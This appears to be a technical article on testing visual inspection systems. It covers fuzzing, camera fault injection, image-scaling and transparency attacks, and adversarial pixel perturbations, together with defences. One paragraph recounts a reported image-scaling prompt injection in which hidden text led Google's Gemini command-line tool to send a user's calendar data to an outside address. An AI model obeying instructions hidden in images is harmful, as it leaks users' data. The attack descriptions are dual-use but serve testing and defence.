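This is old work on one face detector, so it isn't evidence of how common such bugs are in today's libraries. But the technique is easy to adapt to inspection systems. A tester can start with an image of a part known to be defective and make the program crash whenever the verdict is "pass".

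The first difficulty in fuzzing a whole inspection station is speed. LLVM recommends its fuzzer for code that handles an input in under 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, 10.1 million mutations take about 28 hours. The honeycomb station takes about 15 seconds per picture, so the same search would take nearly five years. It is more practical to fuzz the decoder alone and then test the whole station with only the few thousand images that the fuzzer kept. Two thousand images would take just over eight hours.

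The tester also needs a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding what the correct result is. With the face, a person could look at the picture and see that the program was wrong. With a defective part, the fuzzer will often cover the defect in grey, so the model correctly finds no damage in the picture but the defective part still escapes. A better rule is that the system may reject or hold a defective part, but passing it always counts as a failure, even if the defect is no longer visible in the picture.

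### Fuzzing the code behind the model

After decoding and preparation, the image enters the machine-learning framework as a tensor. The framework performs each mathematical operation with a fast, low-level routine called a *kernel*. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool that fuzzes these kernels directly.

IvySyn puts a wrapper around each kernel and then runs the framework's own test programs. When a test program calls a kernel, the wrapper calls that kernel repeatedly with altered inputs of the correct type. For example, it may replace a tensor with one that has a dimension of size zero, fifteen dimensions or enormous values. If the kernel crashes, IvySyn tries to write a short Python program that developers can use to reproduce the crash through the framework's public functions.

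IvySyn fuzzed 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow and PyTorch and found crashes in 184. For 135 of these, it could write a Python program that triggers the crash. As a result, developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers.

IvySyn does not use code coverage, but it found 80 crashes in 308 TensorFlow kernels, while Google's coverage-guided fuzzer, Atheris, found 47. When Christou and colleagues gave Atheris the same type information that IvySyn had, it found 64. Choosing the right kind of input apparently mattered more here than tracking which code had run. The researchers based their list of input alterations on about 240 earlier TensorFlow vulnerabilities and some PyTorch bug reports, and they acknowledge that this may favour the two frameworks they tested.

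Tensors with random dimensions, including zero, accounted for 46 of the 135 reproducible crashes, more than any other alteration. An image with no rows would become such a tensor if no earlier step rejected it. Many other crashes depend on settings that the inspection software's developer chooses and an image can't change, so an attacker couldn't trigger all 184 crashes with images alone.

Newer tools look for errors that produce no crash. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) varies the settings of individual operations on graphics processors, and found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them silent memory errors. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a fuzzer that runs the same calculation in two ways and compares the results. It found a PyTorch bug, CVE-2025-46148, in which the compiler combined several operations to save time and wrongly assumed that a value could not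 be zero. The program finished normally but gave the wrong numbers. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it.

An inspection team can make the same comparison with its own model by running a set of pictures on the station's graphics processor and again on an ordinary processor. Small differences in the outputs are normal because the two processors round numbers differently. A part that passes on one and fails on the other needs investigation.

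### Faults between the camera and the computer

Testers use *fault injection* for raw frames that go wrong on the way from the camera, because a file fuzzer doesn't cover them. They deliberately cause a known fault and watch how the system reacts.

Most real cameras can't produce a fault on request, which makes them awkward to use for these tests. *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles* (Rai, 2026) describes a device that General Motors built to take the camera's place. It plugs into the same connection and sends a normal video stream until a test program triggers a fault. It can then corrupt a checksum, drop or shorten lines, leave out the marker that ends a frame, or freeze the picture. A companion board adds electrical faults such as a short circuit. The test program can repeat a fault at exactly the same frame number, so engineers don't have to wait for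 a problem such as a loose cable to recur. Rai says this speeds up debugging but gives no figures.

The device is for cars, but the faults on its list can also occur on an inspection line. Dropped data is probably the most common. If a 61-megapixel frame uses two bytes per pixel and travels in packets of 9,000 bytes, it needs about 13,600 packets. Losing one leaves a gap of 4,500 pixels, which could cover a thin crack running along the row. Tests should therefore drop a single packet as well as half the frame, because software that detects the large loss may still accept a frame with the small one.

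GM's list doesn't include late or out-of-order frames. A tester can produce both by replaying a recording with one frame delayed or two swapped. *Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems*, by Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues, describes a general tool for this kind of work that lets users define their own faults for video and other data.

The choice of parts in the recording also affects whether the test exposes a fault. If all the parts are good, a system that gives each part the previous part's verdict will get every verdict right except perhaps the first. If the parts are instead good, defective, good, good, defective, defective, the same fault produces at least three wrong verdicts, because the system passes the defective second and fifth parts and rejects the good third part.

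The system can detect a repeated or misplaced frame only if the camera numbers each frame. If the receiving software numbers frames as they arrive, a frozen picture gets a fresh number every time and looks new.

VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, applied some of this testing to a robot cell that inspects vehicle bodies. In the project's test case *UC11_TC_34*, the tester injects faults of different types and rates into the robot's cameras, and the quality-control system has to detect which faults were injected. *UC11_TC_33* does the same with recorded images. VALU3S's *Camera Fault Injection Tool (CamFITool)* describes the project's tool, which can add faults to a live camera or to stored images.

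The abstract of *manipulation of camera sensor data via fault injection for anomaly detection studies* reports that the project also produced a set of 5,000 normal and 5,000 faulty images from a bus-chassis inspection. Only two of the seven fault types, motion blur and partial loss, closely resemble camera faults. The other five are standard image-processing operations, such as thickening or thinning bright areas. None of the seven delays, repeats or reorders frames.

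Both VALU3S test cases require the system to detect the fault, and one also requires a report. Neither specifies what should happen to the vehicle. A system could report the fault correctly and still pass the part, so the expected result also has to include the safe verdict.

### A test table for one engine image

An imaginary station examines turbine blades through a borescope. Its input contract requires an 8-bit colour PNG of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, no more than two seconds old, with a frame number from the camera and a blade number from the controller. The test picture shows a cracked blade that the station normally rejects. Nobody can sign off a held blade until an inspector has looked at it directly.

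| Input | Required reaction | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| File that ends halfway through | Refuse it, log "incomplete file", hold the blade | The log reports the missing end marker, and the blade has no score |
| Header giving 50,000 by 50,000 pixels | Refuse it before reserving memory, log the dimensions, hold the blade | Memory use stays in its normal range |
| Pixel data that doesn't match its checksum | Refuse it, log the checksum error, hold the blade | The log identifies the damaged chunk, and the blade has no score |
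| Photoshop file with a name ending in .png | Refuse it, log the real format, hold the blade | A trace shows that the Photoshop decoder never started |
| Grey picture with one channel | Refuse it, log the channel count, hold the blade | The memory checker reports no error, and the model never ran |
| 12-bit values in a 16-bit file | Refuse it, log the bit depth, hold the blade | The software made no 8-bit copy |
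| Red and blue exchanged for the whole session | Refuse the pictures, log the colour error, hold all the blades | The log gives the measured colour of a reference patch |
| Completely black frame | Refuse it, log "no contrast", hold the blade | The score field is empty, with neither a number nor NaN in it |
| Frame whose last 300 rows never arrive | Refuse it, log the missing rows, hold the blade | The log counts 300 rows, and no saved picture contains rows from another blade |
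| The previous blade's frame, sent again | Refuse it, log the repeated number, hold the current blade | The current blade's record contains no result from the old frame |
| Frame that arrives after five seconds | Hold the blade at two seconds, log the delay, refuse the frame when it comes | The next blade's verdict carries the number of its own frame |
| Two frames in reverse order | Refuse both, log the sequence error, hold both blades | Neither blade has a pass or a reject |

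Swapped colours are the only case here that the station can't detect from the file and its frame number. It can detect them only by photographing something of known colour, such as a patch that the inspector holds in front of the borescope at the start of each session. A station without such a patch will fail the test in this row, and its owner should know that before the model misses corrosion.

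Each malformed image of a cracked blade should be tested right after a good blade that the station has passed. If a bug makes the software repeat its last verdict, the cracked blade will pass and the tester will see the failure. If the last verdict had been "hold", the same bug would have produced another "hold" and looked correct.

After each test case, the tester sends an ordinary picture of a good blade and one of a cracked blade, and both must get their usual verdicts. This shows whether the malformed image has left anything in memory that changes later verdicts.

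A station that held every blade would pass every case in the table, so the test also needs valid pictures. If the station accepts 1,000 out of 1,000, its true rate of wrong refusals is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence, provided the pictures resemble those it will receive in service.

The tester should confirm the hold in the system that controls the part, because a "held" log entry proves only that the software wrote the entry. For the blade, this means checking the maintenance record, and for a part on a conveyor, the position of the gate.

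### Turning failures into permanent tests

When a malformed image causes a failure, the team saves it and tests the software with it again after every later change, a practice called *regression testing*. LibFuzzer can run each saved file once without mutating it, and LLVM suggests doing so automatically whenever developers change the code.

For inspection systems, the saved file should be stored with the response the system is expected to give. A fuzzer's own regression test passes if the program doesn't crash, and a careless fix can pass it by catching the error and letting the part through. The inspection test should fail unless the system rejects the image, logs the correct reason and holds the part. It is useful to run this test on the unfixed software first, because a test that passes there isn't detecting the fault.

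The team has to store a malformed test file byte for byte, because opening a broken PNG in an image editor and saving it again usually produces a valid PNG, which no longer tests how the decoder handles malformed input. For a camera fault, the team has to store the original frames, the type of fault and the frame number at which it occurred.

These tests should also run when the inspection code hasn't changed, because a new version of OpenCV, a graphics driver or the camera's firmware can bring back an old failure or change how a decoder handles truncated files.

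### What fuzzing cannot show

A decoder can still have bugs after a fuzzer finds none, because the fuzzer may have run every line of code without trying the combination of values that triggers them. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) presents a tool that reads PyTorch's source code without running it, looking for places where one layer relies on a check that another layer never made. The tool reported 31 bugs, of which maintainers have confirmed 26. The fuzzers in the comparison missed 30 bugs that the tool found.

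Coverage-guided fuzzing also requires adding counters to the program, which usually takes access to the source code. Station owners often don't have that access for the camera maker's software. They can still send malformed frames and watch what happens, but without coverage data they have little idea how much of the software they have tested.

A model can misjudge an image even when the decoder has processed it correctly, so some researchers apply the fuzzing loop to the model as well. *FuzzInsight* (2026) varies the lighting and adds motion blur and sensor noise to images, then measures coverage by the activity inside the neural network instead of by which code ran. Code coverage reveals very little about a network because nearly the same lines run for every image.

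A tester also cannot turn a fuzzing result into a failure rate, because a fuzzer chooses its images to reach unusual code and they are not a random sample of what the line will receive. This holds even if two weeks of fuzzing produce a billion images and no crash.

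## How can the software and a person see different pictures in the same file?

A valid image file can decode without a warning and still show a person one picture and the model another. The pixels depend partly on the program that opens the file, which decides how to handle rounding, size, transparency, orientation and colour. An inspector's viewer may handle these differently from the software on the production line. The difference is usually harmless, but it can be large enough to remove a scratch, and an attacker can sometimes use it to give the model a picture of their choice.

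### Different readings of one file

JPEG stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns, and the decoder adds the waves to get the pixels back. The formula is fixed, but some libraries use a faster approximation that gives slightly different values (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*).

Orientation can change the picture much more. Many cameras store a photograph as the sensor recorded it and add a tag with the angle to turn it. Ordinary viewers turn the picture, and so does OpenCV's usual loading function, but Pillow doesn't unless the programmer adds a step. If engineers mark defects in a viewer that turns the pictures and then train with software that doesn't, the marks land on the wrong part of the metal.

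A file can also contain a colour profile, which defines the colours its numbers stand for. Image viewers often apply it, but code that loads pictures for a model often ignores it. Video hardware adds another difference. According to *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, many decoding chips use a format called NV12. It keeps the brightness of every pixel but only one colour reading for each 2-by-2 block of pixels, so a rust spot one pixel wide loses most of its colour.

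### What resizing throws away

Reducing a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side turns each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one pixel. *Nearest-neighbour* resizing, the simplest method, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. The model therefore receives only 65,536 of the original 1,048,576 pixels.

Suppose a part has a vertical scratch two pixels wide, and the software reads only every fourth column of the picture. The scratch can lie in four positions relative to those columns. In two of them, it falls entirely between the columns and disappears, even though no attacker is involved. In the other two, it comes out one pixel wide, which is twice its true width relative to the picture.

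Other methods use more of each block. Basic *bilinear* resizing blends the four pixels around the block's centre, and *area averaging* takes the mean of all 16.

| Method | Pixels used in each block of 16 | Effect on the scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | Vanishes in two of the four positions, keeps full contrast in two |
| Basic bilinear | 4 | Vanishes in one position, keeps half its contrast in two and all of it in one |
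| Area averaging | 16 | Never vanishes; keeps half its contrast in three positions and a quarter, spread over two columns, in one |

The exact size of the original also matters. If the reduction factor is an odd whole number, the centre of each block falls on a single pixel. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) notes that OpenCV and TensorFlow then effectively copy that pixel. For a camera image of 1,280 pixels a side, the factor is five. The model's picture then depends on only one pixel in 25, and a scratch two pixels wide vanishes in three positions out of five. Upgrading the camera could therefore lose scratches that the old one showed.

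Two libraries may also copy different pixels when shrinking the same picture. Wang and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour method to shrink a test pattern from 6 by 6 pixels to 3 by 3. Pillow returned an all-black picture and OpenCV an all-white one. At a factor of four, OpenCV copies the first column of every four and Pillow copies the third. A scratch two pixels wide covers exactly one odd-numbered column, so it appears in only one library's output. If engineers test with Pillow but the station runs OpenCV, every such scratch they saw in testing will be missing from the station's shrunken pictures.

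Even with area averaging, a very large reduction can hide small defects. If the honeycomb station shrank its 61-megapixel frame to 256 by 256, a two-pixel scratch would keep only about a fifteenth of its contrast, which may be less than the ordinary variation in the metal. To keep such scratches visible, the software would have to cut the frame into tiles and inspect each one at or near full size.

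### What the mismatches cost

*SysNoise* trained each model with one set of software and tested it with others. It compared four decoders (Pillow, OpenCV, FFmpeg and NVIDIA's DALI) and 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV. It also converted pictures to a video colour format and back, and changed details of the models' arithmetic. The tests covered 26 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as well as five object detectors and three models that label every pixel of a street scene.

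ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, correctly classified 76.4% of the ImageNet pictures with its original software. Changing the decoder lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point, the worst resizing method lowered it by 1.7, and all the changes together lowered it by 4. The smallest model, built to run on a microcontroller, lost 9.3 points from the worst resizing method alone, so inspection systems that run on a small processor inside the camera may be especially sensitive to how images are resized.

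Changing the decoder barely affected the object detectors, but resizing lowered one detector's score from 37.4 to about 34.2 on a standard 100-point measure. All the changes together lowered its score by 10.7 points, and much of that drop came from differences inside and after the model. Decoding and resizing barely lowered the street-scene models' scores.

Inspection could suffer more than these averages suggest, because a resizer that drops some pixels may remove most of a fine scratch while leaving a cat recognisable. *SysNoise* included no inspection pictures, so this is a guess. A net loss of 1 point also understates how many results changed, because pictures that the model newly gets right cancel out others that it newly gets wrong.

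The evidence on how much the choice of decoder matters is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg differed by only a few hundredths of a point, but in one *SysNoise* experiment, a model trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the pictures. The effect may depend on versions and settings, so a station's owner should measure it with the software the station uses.

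Common ways of making models more robust helped little. *Data augmentation*, or training on altered copies of the pictures, made ResNet-50 less sensitive to a change of decoder but more sensitive to a change of resizing method. *Adversarial training*, which uses pictures altered to fool the model, increased the loss for about 80% of the mismatches. This is probably because neither method trains the model on the changes a different resizer makes, which are often concentrated along edges and corners.

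Picking the decoder or resizing method at random during training worked better. A ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.1% and 76.6% across six resizing methods. Mixed training narrowed the range to 75.8% to 76.4%. Mixed training is useful if a station's software may change, but it can't restore a scratch that the resizer has removed.

### Hiding one picture inside another

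In an *image-scaling attack*, someone alters the pixels that the resizing method reads and leaves most of the others alone. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, credits the discovery to Xiao and colleagues in 2017, the year in which they also reported decoder flaws in OpenCV. If S is the original picture, A the altered one and T the picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, the attack has to meet two conditions:

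1. A looks like S to a person.
2. A matches T after resizing.

Quiring and colleagues express this as a search for the smallest total change, ‖A − S‖², that keeps every pixel of scale(A) within a small tolerance ε of T. Both conditions can be met because the pixels that determine the scaled image are a small share of the original, about 6% in the nearest-neighbour example above. That share falls as the original gets larger.

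The attack works on any model, because resizing produces the false picture before the model runs. A better model would only recognise the false picture more reliably. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the model's design or training data.

Lohn hid 299-by-299-pixel pictures in 1,000 larger pictures, each 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, changing at most 9% of the pixels. The InceptionV3 classifier was right 86.9% of the time on ordinary pictures. On the altered ones, it gave the hidden picture's label 86.6% of the time and the visible picture's label 0.2% of the time. A second classifier, VGG16, takes 224-by-224-pixel pictures and never gave the hidden picture's label as its first choice. But its accuracy on the visible pictures fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, so an attack designed for the wrong input size can still make a classifier less accurate.

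On an inspection line, the attacker must be able to submit image files, as a supplier can when it delivers images with its goods. Painting the pattern on a part would hardly work, because its dots would have to line up with individual pixels on the sensor. A supplier who controls the file could more easily send a picture of a different, good weld. The scaling attack has an advantage over this only if a person also looks at the file. For example, an inspector might check the serial number in the full-size picture while the software analyzes a smaller version that doesn't show the crack. Attackers can also use scaling to hide altered pictures in training data.

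Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers working on defences, said in August 2020 that nobody had reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Five years later, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described successful tests of the attack on several live Google products, including the web version of the Gemini chatbot, its command-line tool and Google Assistant on a phone. Each picture looked harmless until the system shrank it, which revealed text that the model took as an instruction. In one test, the command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an outside address without asking, because its settings approved such actions automatically.

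The researchers worked out each product's resizing method from its response to checkerboards and other test patterns, so keeping the method secret gives limited protection. None of these products inspects parts, but the findings show that published defences don't always reach the software people use.

### Stopping and detecting scaling attacks

Area averaging makes the attack much harder because every pixel in a block counts equally. Suppose a block of 16 pixels, all with the value 200, is reduced to one pixel, and an attacker wants that pixel to have the value 50. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker needs to change only one pixel in the block. With area averaging, the 16 values have to fall by 2,400 in total, and none can fall by more than 200, so the attacker must change at least 12 pixels. A person would probably notice.

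Lohn tested a related method, *anti-aliasing*, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of a wide neighbourhood of pixels. The classifier then labelled the file as the hidden picture 0.3% of the time and as the visible picture 82.1% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 2 points, and resizing large pictures could take far longer. In 2020, anti-aliasing was off by default in TensorFlow and OpenCV.

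Researchers disagree about how much a better resizing method helps prevent the attack. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, claim a defence against every variant. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, attacked the resizing method and the model together and found most scaling defences ineffective. Both results can be true, because a defence that keeps an unrelated picture from reaching the model may still let through a small change that fools it. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the resizing method and recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. This is practical for a station with a fixed camera, because its owner knows what image size to expect.

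A station can also look for signs of an attack. One method shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. A hidden picture produces a large difference. Another method replaces the pixels that the resizer reads with values based on their neighbours, then checks how much the picture changes. A third breaks the picture down into wave patterns and looks for peaks at predictable frequencies, which appear when pixels have been altered at regular intervals.

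Quiring and colleagues tested these methods on 585 attack pictures and 585 ordinary ones for each of seven combinations of library and resizing method. They used half the pictures to set the alarm thresholds, allowing 1% false alarms, and the other half to measure accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small area changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, enlarge and compare | 98.5% | 49.7% |
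| Repair from neighbours and compare | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Distance of peaks from expected frequencies | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected frequencies | 99.9% | 89.8% |

The second column is more relevant to inspection, because an attacker who wants a defective part to pass only needs to cover the defect. The small area in this test was 225 pixels, or about 0.45% of the reduced picture. In a picture of that size, a typical dent on the steel sleeves that Ashraf studied would cover about 40 pixels, so a change that hid it would probably be harder to detect than the one tested.

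An attacker who knows the detector can also evade it. When Quiring and colleagues added false peaks to the pictures, the peak-distance detector's accuracy fell to about 50%, while the hidden picture still had its intended effect in 98% of cases. The comparison methods should resist this better, but on their own they are poor at finding small changes. The researchers therefore recommend combining the two approaches and using detection alongside a safer resizing method.

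Ordinary parts may also cause false alarms. An older detector that counted peaks at any frequency would have flagged an unaltered photograph of a radiator grille. A honeycomb engine part has a similar repeating pattern, so a detector on a line that inspects such parts should be calibrated on pictures of real honeycomb.

### Pictures hidden by transparency

PNG, TIFF and some other formats can store an *alpha channel*, which gives each pixel a transparency value α from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A viewer blends the picture with its background:

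displayed brightness = α × stored brightness + (1 − α) × background brightness.

On a white background, with a brightness of 1, a nearly black pixel with a brightness of 0.1 and an α of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, a medium grey. Software that drops the alpha channel passes the original 0.1 to the model. With a suitable α for every pixel, a person sees a different picture from the one the model receives, even without resizing.

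Xia and Chen presented this attack in *AlphaDog* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They read the source code of 80 open-source vision models and tested 20 online services. Ninety-eight of the 100 dropped the alpha channel, and the other two blended the picture with solid black or white. Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack pictures, including some designed for the two exceptions, and report that the attack always worked if the system could open the format. In a separate test, 20 volunteers saw only the harmless pictures. One example looks to a person like an X-ray of a healthy hand, but Google's Bard reported a dislocation.

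The perfect score mainly reflects how the code loads pictures, since each model received a clear picture and only had to recognise it. The attack works only on grey areas, because one α value controls all three colours. Most colour photographs are therefore unaffected, but radiographs and many thermal images are vulnerable because they are entirely grey.

Xia and Chen also built a detector that compares the stored brightness values with the values a person would see against 256 different backgrounds. It correctly classified all 1,000 attack pictures and 1,000 ordinary ones, though the ordinary ones came from internet searches. An inspection station rarely needs such a detector. Transparency serves no purpose in its camera images, so the software can refuse any file with an alpha channel and hold the part.

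Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, extended the attack to video. They combined pairs of driving videos and gave the results to five object detectors. They report a 100% success rate, meaning that the detector's output always resembled the hidden video more than any other candidate. But the output's average overlap with the hidden video's labelled objects was only 44%, against 8% for the visible video. In a larger test with 6,660 videos, a model that names actions ranked the hidden action first in 71.6% of cases and the visible one first in 0.06%.

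The attack only works in formats that store transparency, such as WebM, so it doesn't affect borescope recordings in ordinary MP4 or AVI files. Yi and colleagues suggest blending each frame with black before passing it to the model, as most video players do before displaying it. The model and the inspector then get the same picture only if the inspector's player also uses black.

### Comparing the two pipelines

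A single test can expose most of these mismatches. The tester runs the same files through the software used in training and the software on the station, then compares the results:

1. Choose pictures of good and defective parts, including several with scores close to the threshold. Add artificial pictures with a two-pixel line in every possible position, an orientation tag, a colour profile or an alpha channel.
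2. Save the pixels from both pipelines after decoding, after resizing and just before the model.
3. Find the largest difference at each stage and where it occurs.
4. Compare the scores and verdicts for each part.

Comparing the pixels from the two pipelines after each stage shows where they first differ, and so where to look for the cause. The comparison also catches a wrong bit depth or channel order. A difference of one brightness level after decoding is probably rounding, while large differences along edges after resizing suggest that the pipelines use different resizing methods.

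The average difference between two pipelines' pictures is a poor guide to whether one of them has lost a defect. Suppose one pipeline loses a scratch that is 40 pixels long, one pixel wide and 100 levels brighter than the metal around it. In a 256 by 256 picture, the largest difference is 100 levels, but the average is 40 × 100 / 65,536, or about 0.06 levels, which looks like rounding error.

The tester also has to compare verdicts part by part, because individual verdicts can change while the total number of rejects stays the same. They should investigate every change from reject to pass, even if the pixels differ only slightly.

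Pipelines that match can still share a fault, because both may drop transparency or skip the same pixel columns. The tester therefore has to check that the artificial lines are still visible after resizing and that the station rejects the file with the alpha channel.

People also need to see what the model received. Trail of Bits recommends showing a preview of the model's actual input, and found that Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead. An inspection station should save the exact pixels it gave the model and show them beside the original, enlarged without smoothing, so that an inspector can notice when a crack in one picture is missing from the other. If inspectors review only the items that raised an alarm, they can't make this comparison for items that passed, so the software has to make it for every file.

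## How can small pixel changes turn a defect into a pass?

An image with the right size, colours and content can still get the wrong verdict if someone has altered its pixels, each by too little for a person to notice. The attacker works out which changes most affect that particular model and makes thousands of them at once. On public test sets, such attacks have made nearly perfect anomaly detectors perform far worse than guessing.

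### The attack, step by step

Let A(x) be the anomaly score of a picture x. An attacker may lower the score of a defective item so that it passes, or raise the scores of good items to stop the line. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the most that any pixel may change. Researchers usually rescale brightness to between 0 and 1, so with a budget of 2/255, the attacker can make each pixel of an 8-bit picture up to two levels lighter or darker.

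The usual method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which changes the picture in many small steps. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, write each step as

xₙ₊₁ = P{ xₙ + α · sgn(∇L(xₙ)) }, where L(x) = y · A(x).

- xₙ is the picture after n steps, and x₀ is the original.
- y is −1 for a defective item and +1 for a good one. Raising L therefore lowers a defective item's score and raises a good item's.
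- ∇L is the *gradient*, which gives the effect on L of making each pixel slightly brighter. Calculating it requires the model's internals, so this is a white-box attack.
- sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so a pixel with a weak effect moves as far as one with a strong effect.
- α is the step size.
- P is the *projection*, which returns any pixel that has gone over budget to the nearest permitted value.

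Suppose a pixel starts at level 120, the budget is two levels and each step is one level. Three brightening steps would take the pixel to 123, but the projection puts it back to 122.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest possible detector multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A grey picture of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. If the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. The score then falls by

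50,176 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.39.

A defective part that scored 0.70 now scores 0.31, which is below the 0.50 threshold, so it passes. Each pixel contributes less than a hundred-thousandth of a point to the drop. Changing each pixel by just one level would still lower the score to 0.503, slightly too high to pass.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.001, random changes of two levels typically move the score by about 0.002. A station that works well with a noisy camera may therefore still be easy to attack. Cao and colleagues trained two detectors on pictures with added random noise, and the attack still reduced their average AUROC on four kinds of object to below 0.03.

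Real detectors are not linear, and the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the values of the others, so PGD recalculates the gradient after every step. The example also assumes that no pixel is already completely black or white, since the value of such a pixel can change in only one direction.

### How far ordinary detectors fall

Cao and colleagues used a budget of 2/255 to attack five detectors on MVTec AD, the data set with laboratory-made defects. CFA, which performed best on unaltered pictures, fell from an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.002. The other four ended between 0 and 0.023.

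They also tried limiting the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, to 0.2. That is much stricter, since changing every value in a 256 by 256 colour picture by 2/255 gives a total of about 3.5. CFA's score still fell to 0.439, which is worse than guessing, and the other four scores fell to about 0.10 or lower.

An AUROC near 0 means that almost every defective item scored lower than almost every good one. Detectors reach it because the test lowers the scores of defective items and raises those of good ones. A supplier with a bad batch would alter only the pictures of defective parts. If the good parts in the linear example score between 0.2 and 0.4, the altered defective part, at 0.31, falls in the middle of that range. The part would pass, but the AUROC would be around 0.5. AUROC under attack doesn't measure the miss rate, so a respectable value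 doesn't guarantee that few defective parts get through.

### Why training on good items makes this hard to fix

The standard fix is adversarial training. At each training step, the software alters images to fool the current model, then trains the model on those images with the correct labels. A detector trained only on good items can learn this way that an altered good item is still good, but it never trains on altered defects, the case that leads to a defective item passing inspection.

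In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to six existing detectors and attacked them with a budget of 8/255. On MVTec AD, PatchCore scored only 0.143. GLASS scored highest of the six, at 0.267, even though its training already included artificial defects.

Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* by training their own detector with and without artificial defects. Under attack, its AUROC was 0.751 with them and 0.108 without. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the version trained without artificial defects barely worked even on unaltered pictures, with an AUROC of 0.576.

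Supervised models are also vulnerable to PGD, so the lack of defects in the training data can't be the whole reason the attack works. That lack better explains why the usual defense fails.

### Rebuilding the picture

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from pictures. In ordinary image classification, researchers have used one as a purifier, which cleans each picture before the classifier receives it. The purifier adds random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise and the changes together.

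This works badly for inspection because the purifier also removes the defect. Cao and colleagues placed a purifier in front of the CFA detector and varied the amount of noise. With very little noise, the detector scored 0.932 on unaltered MVTec AD pictures but only 0.227 under attack. With more noise, the score under attack peaked at 0.532, barely better than guessing, and the score on unaltered pictures had by then dropped to 0.787.

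The paper's own method, AdvRAD, uses this weakness to detect defects. It trains the diffusion model only on good items, so the model rebuilds any picture as a good item. The anomaly score measures the difference between the picture and its rebuilt version. If a part has a crack and an attacker has altered the picture, the model removes both the crack and the alterations. The crack is still in the input picture, so the part gets a high score.

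AdvRAD averaged 0.939 on unaltered MVTec AD images and 0.811 under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255. Scores under attack varied widely between objects. The score was 0.996 for metal grids but 0.389 for cables, where the attack still made the detector worse than guessing.

The researchers call the clean result on par with the best detectors, which is generous. AdvRAD's 0.939 means that it scores a random defective item below a random good one about 6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for CFA. Its speed is more encouraging. It takes half a second per picture on an old graphics processor because it removes the noise in one step. Removing the noise gradually took 46 seconds and gave no better results.

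Cao and colleagues attacked the whole defence, including its random noise. The noise can mislead an attacker because it changes the gradient on every run, but the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Averaging lowered the score under attack from 0.813 to 0.739 on VisA, a second industrial data set. They also tested four kinds of object from MVTec AD with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The version of AutoAttack that allows for randomness reduced the score to 0.756, compared with 0.969 under plain PGD. AdvRAD scored relatively well on these four kinds of object, so its average over all fifteen would probably be lower.

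### Training on artificial defects

Mirzaei and colleagues make artificial defects by heavily distorting pictures of good items, for example by shuffling pieces of a picture or pasting part of it elsewhere. A separate model checks that the result really differs from a good item, and if it doesn't, the software distorts the picture again.

They then use *contrastive learning*, which teaches a network to place similar pictures close together and different ones far apart. The ordinary version separates any two different pictures, even if both show good items. The researchers call these pairs of good pictures "spurious negative pairs", because pushing good items apart narrows the gap between good and defective ones. Their method, COBRA, adds a term that pushes each good picture away from its own distorted copy. Training includes PGD attacks, so the network has to keep the two apart even under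 attack. During inspection, a part gets a low anomaly score if it closely resembles one of the good training pictures.

Under a PGD attack with a budget of 2/255, COBRA's score on MVTec AD images fell from 0.891 to 0.751, while PatchCore's fell from 0.991 to 0.072. Most of COBRA's protection came from plausible artificial defects. Making them only by cutting and pasting gave a score of 0.708 under attack, compared with 0.129 for rotation alone, probably because a rotated part looks nothing like a damaged one.

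Adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on clean images. COBRA scored only 0.577 on pills without any attack. Across several data sets, replacing adversarial training with ordinary training raised the average clean score from 0.841 to 0.907.

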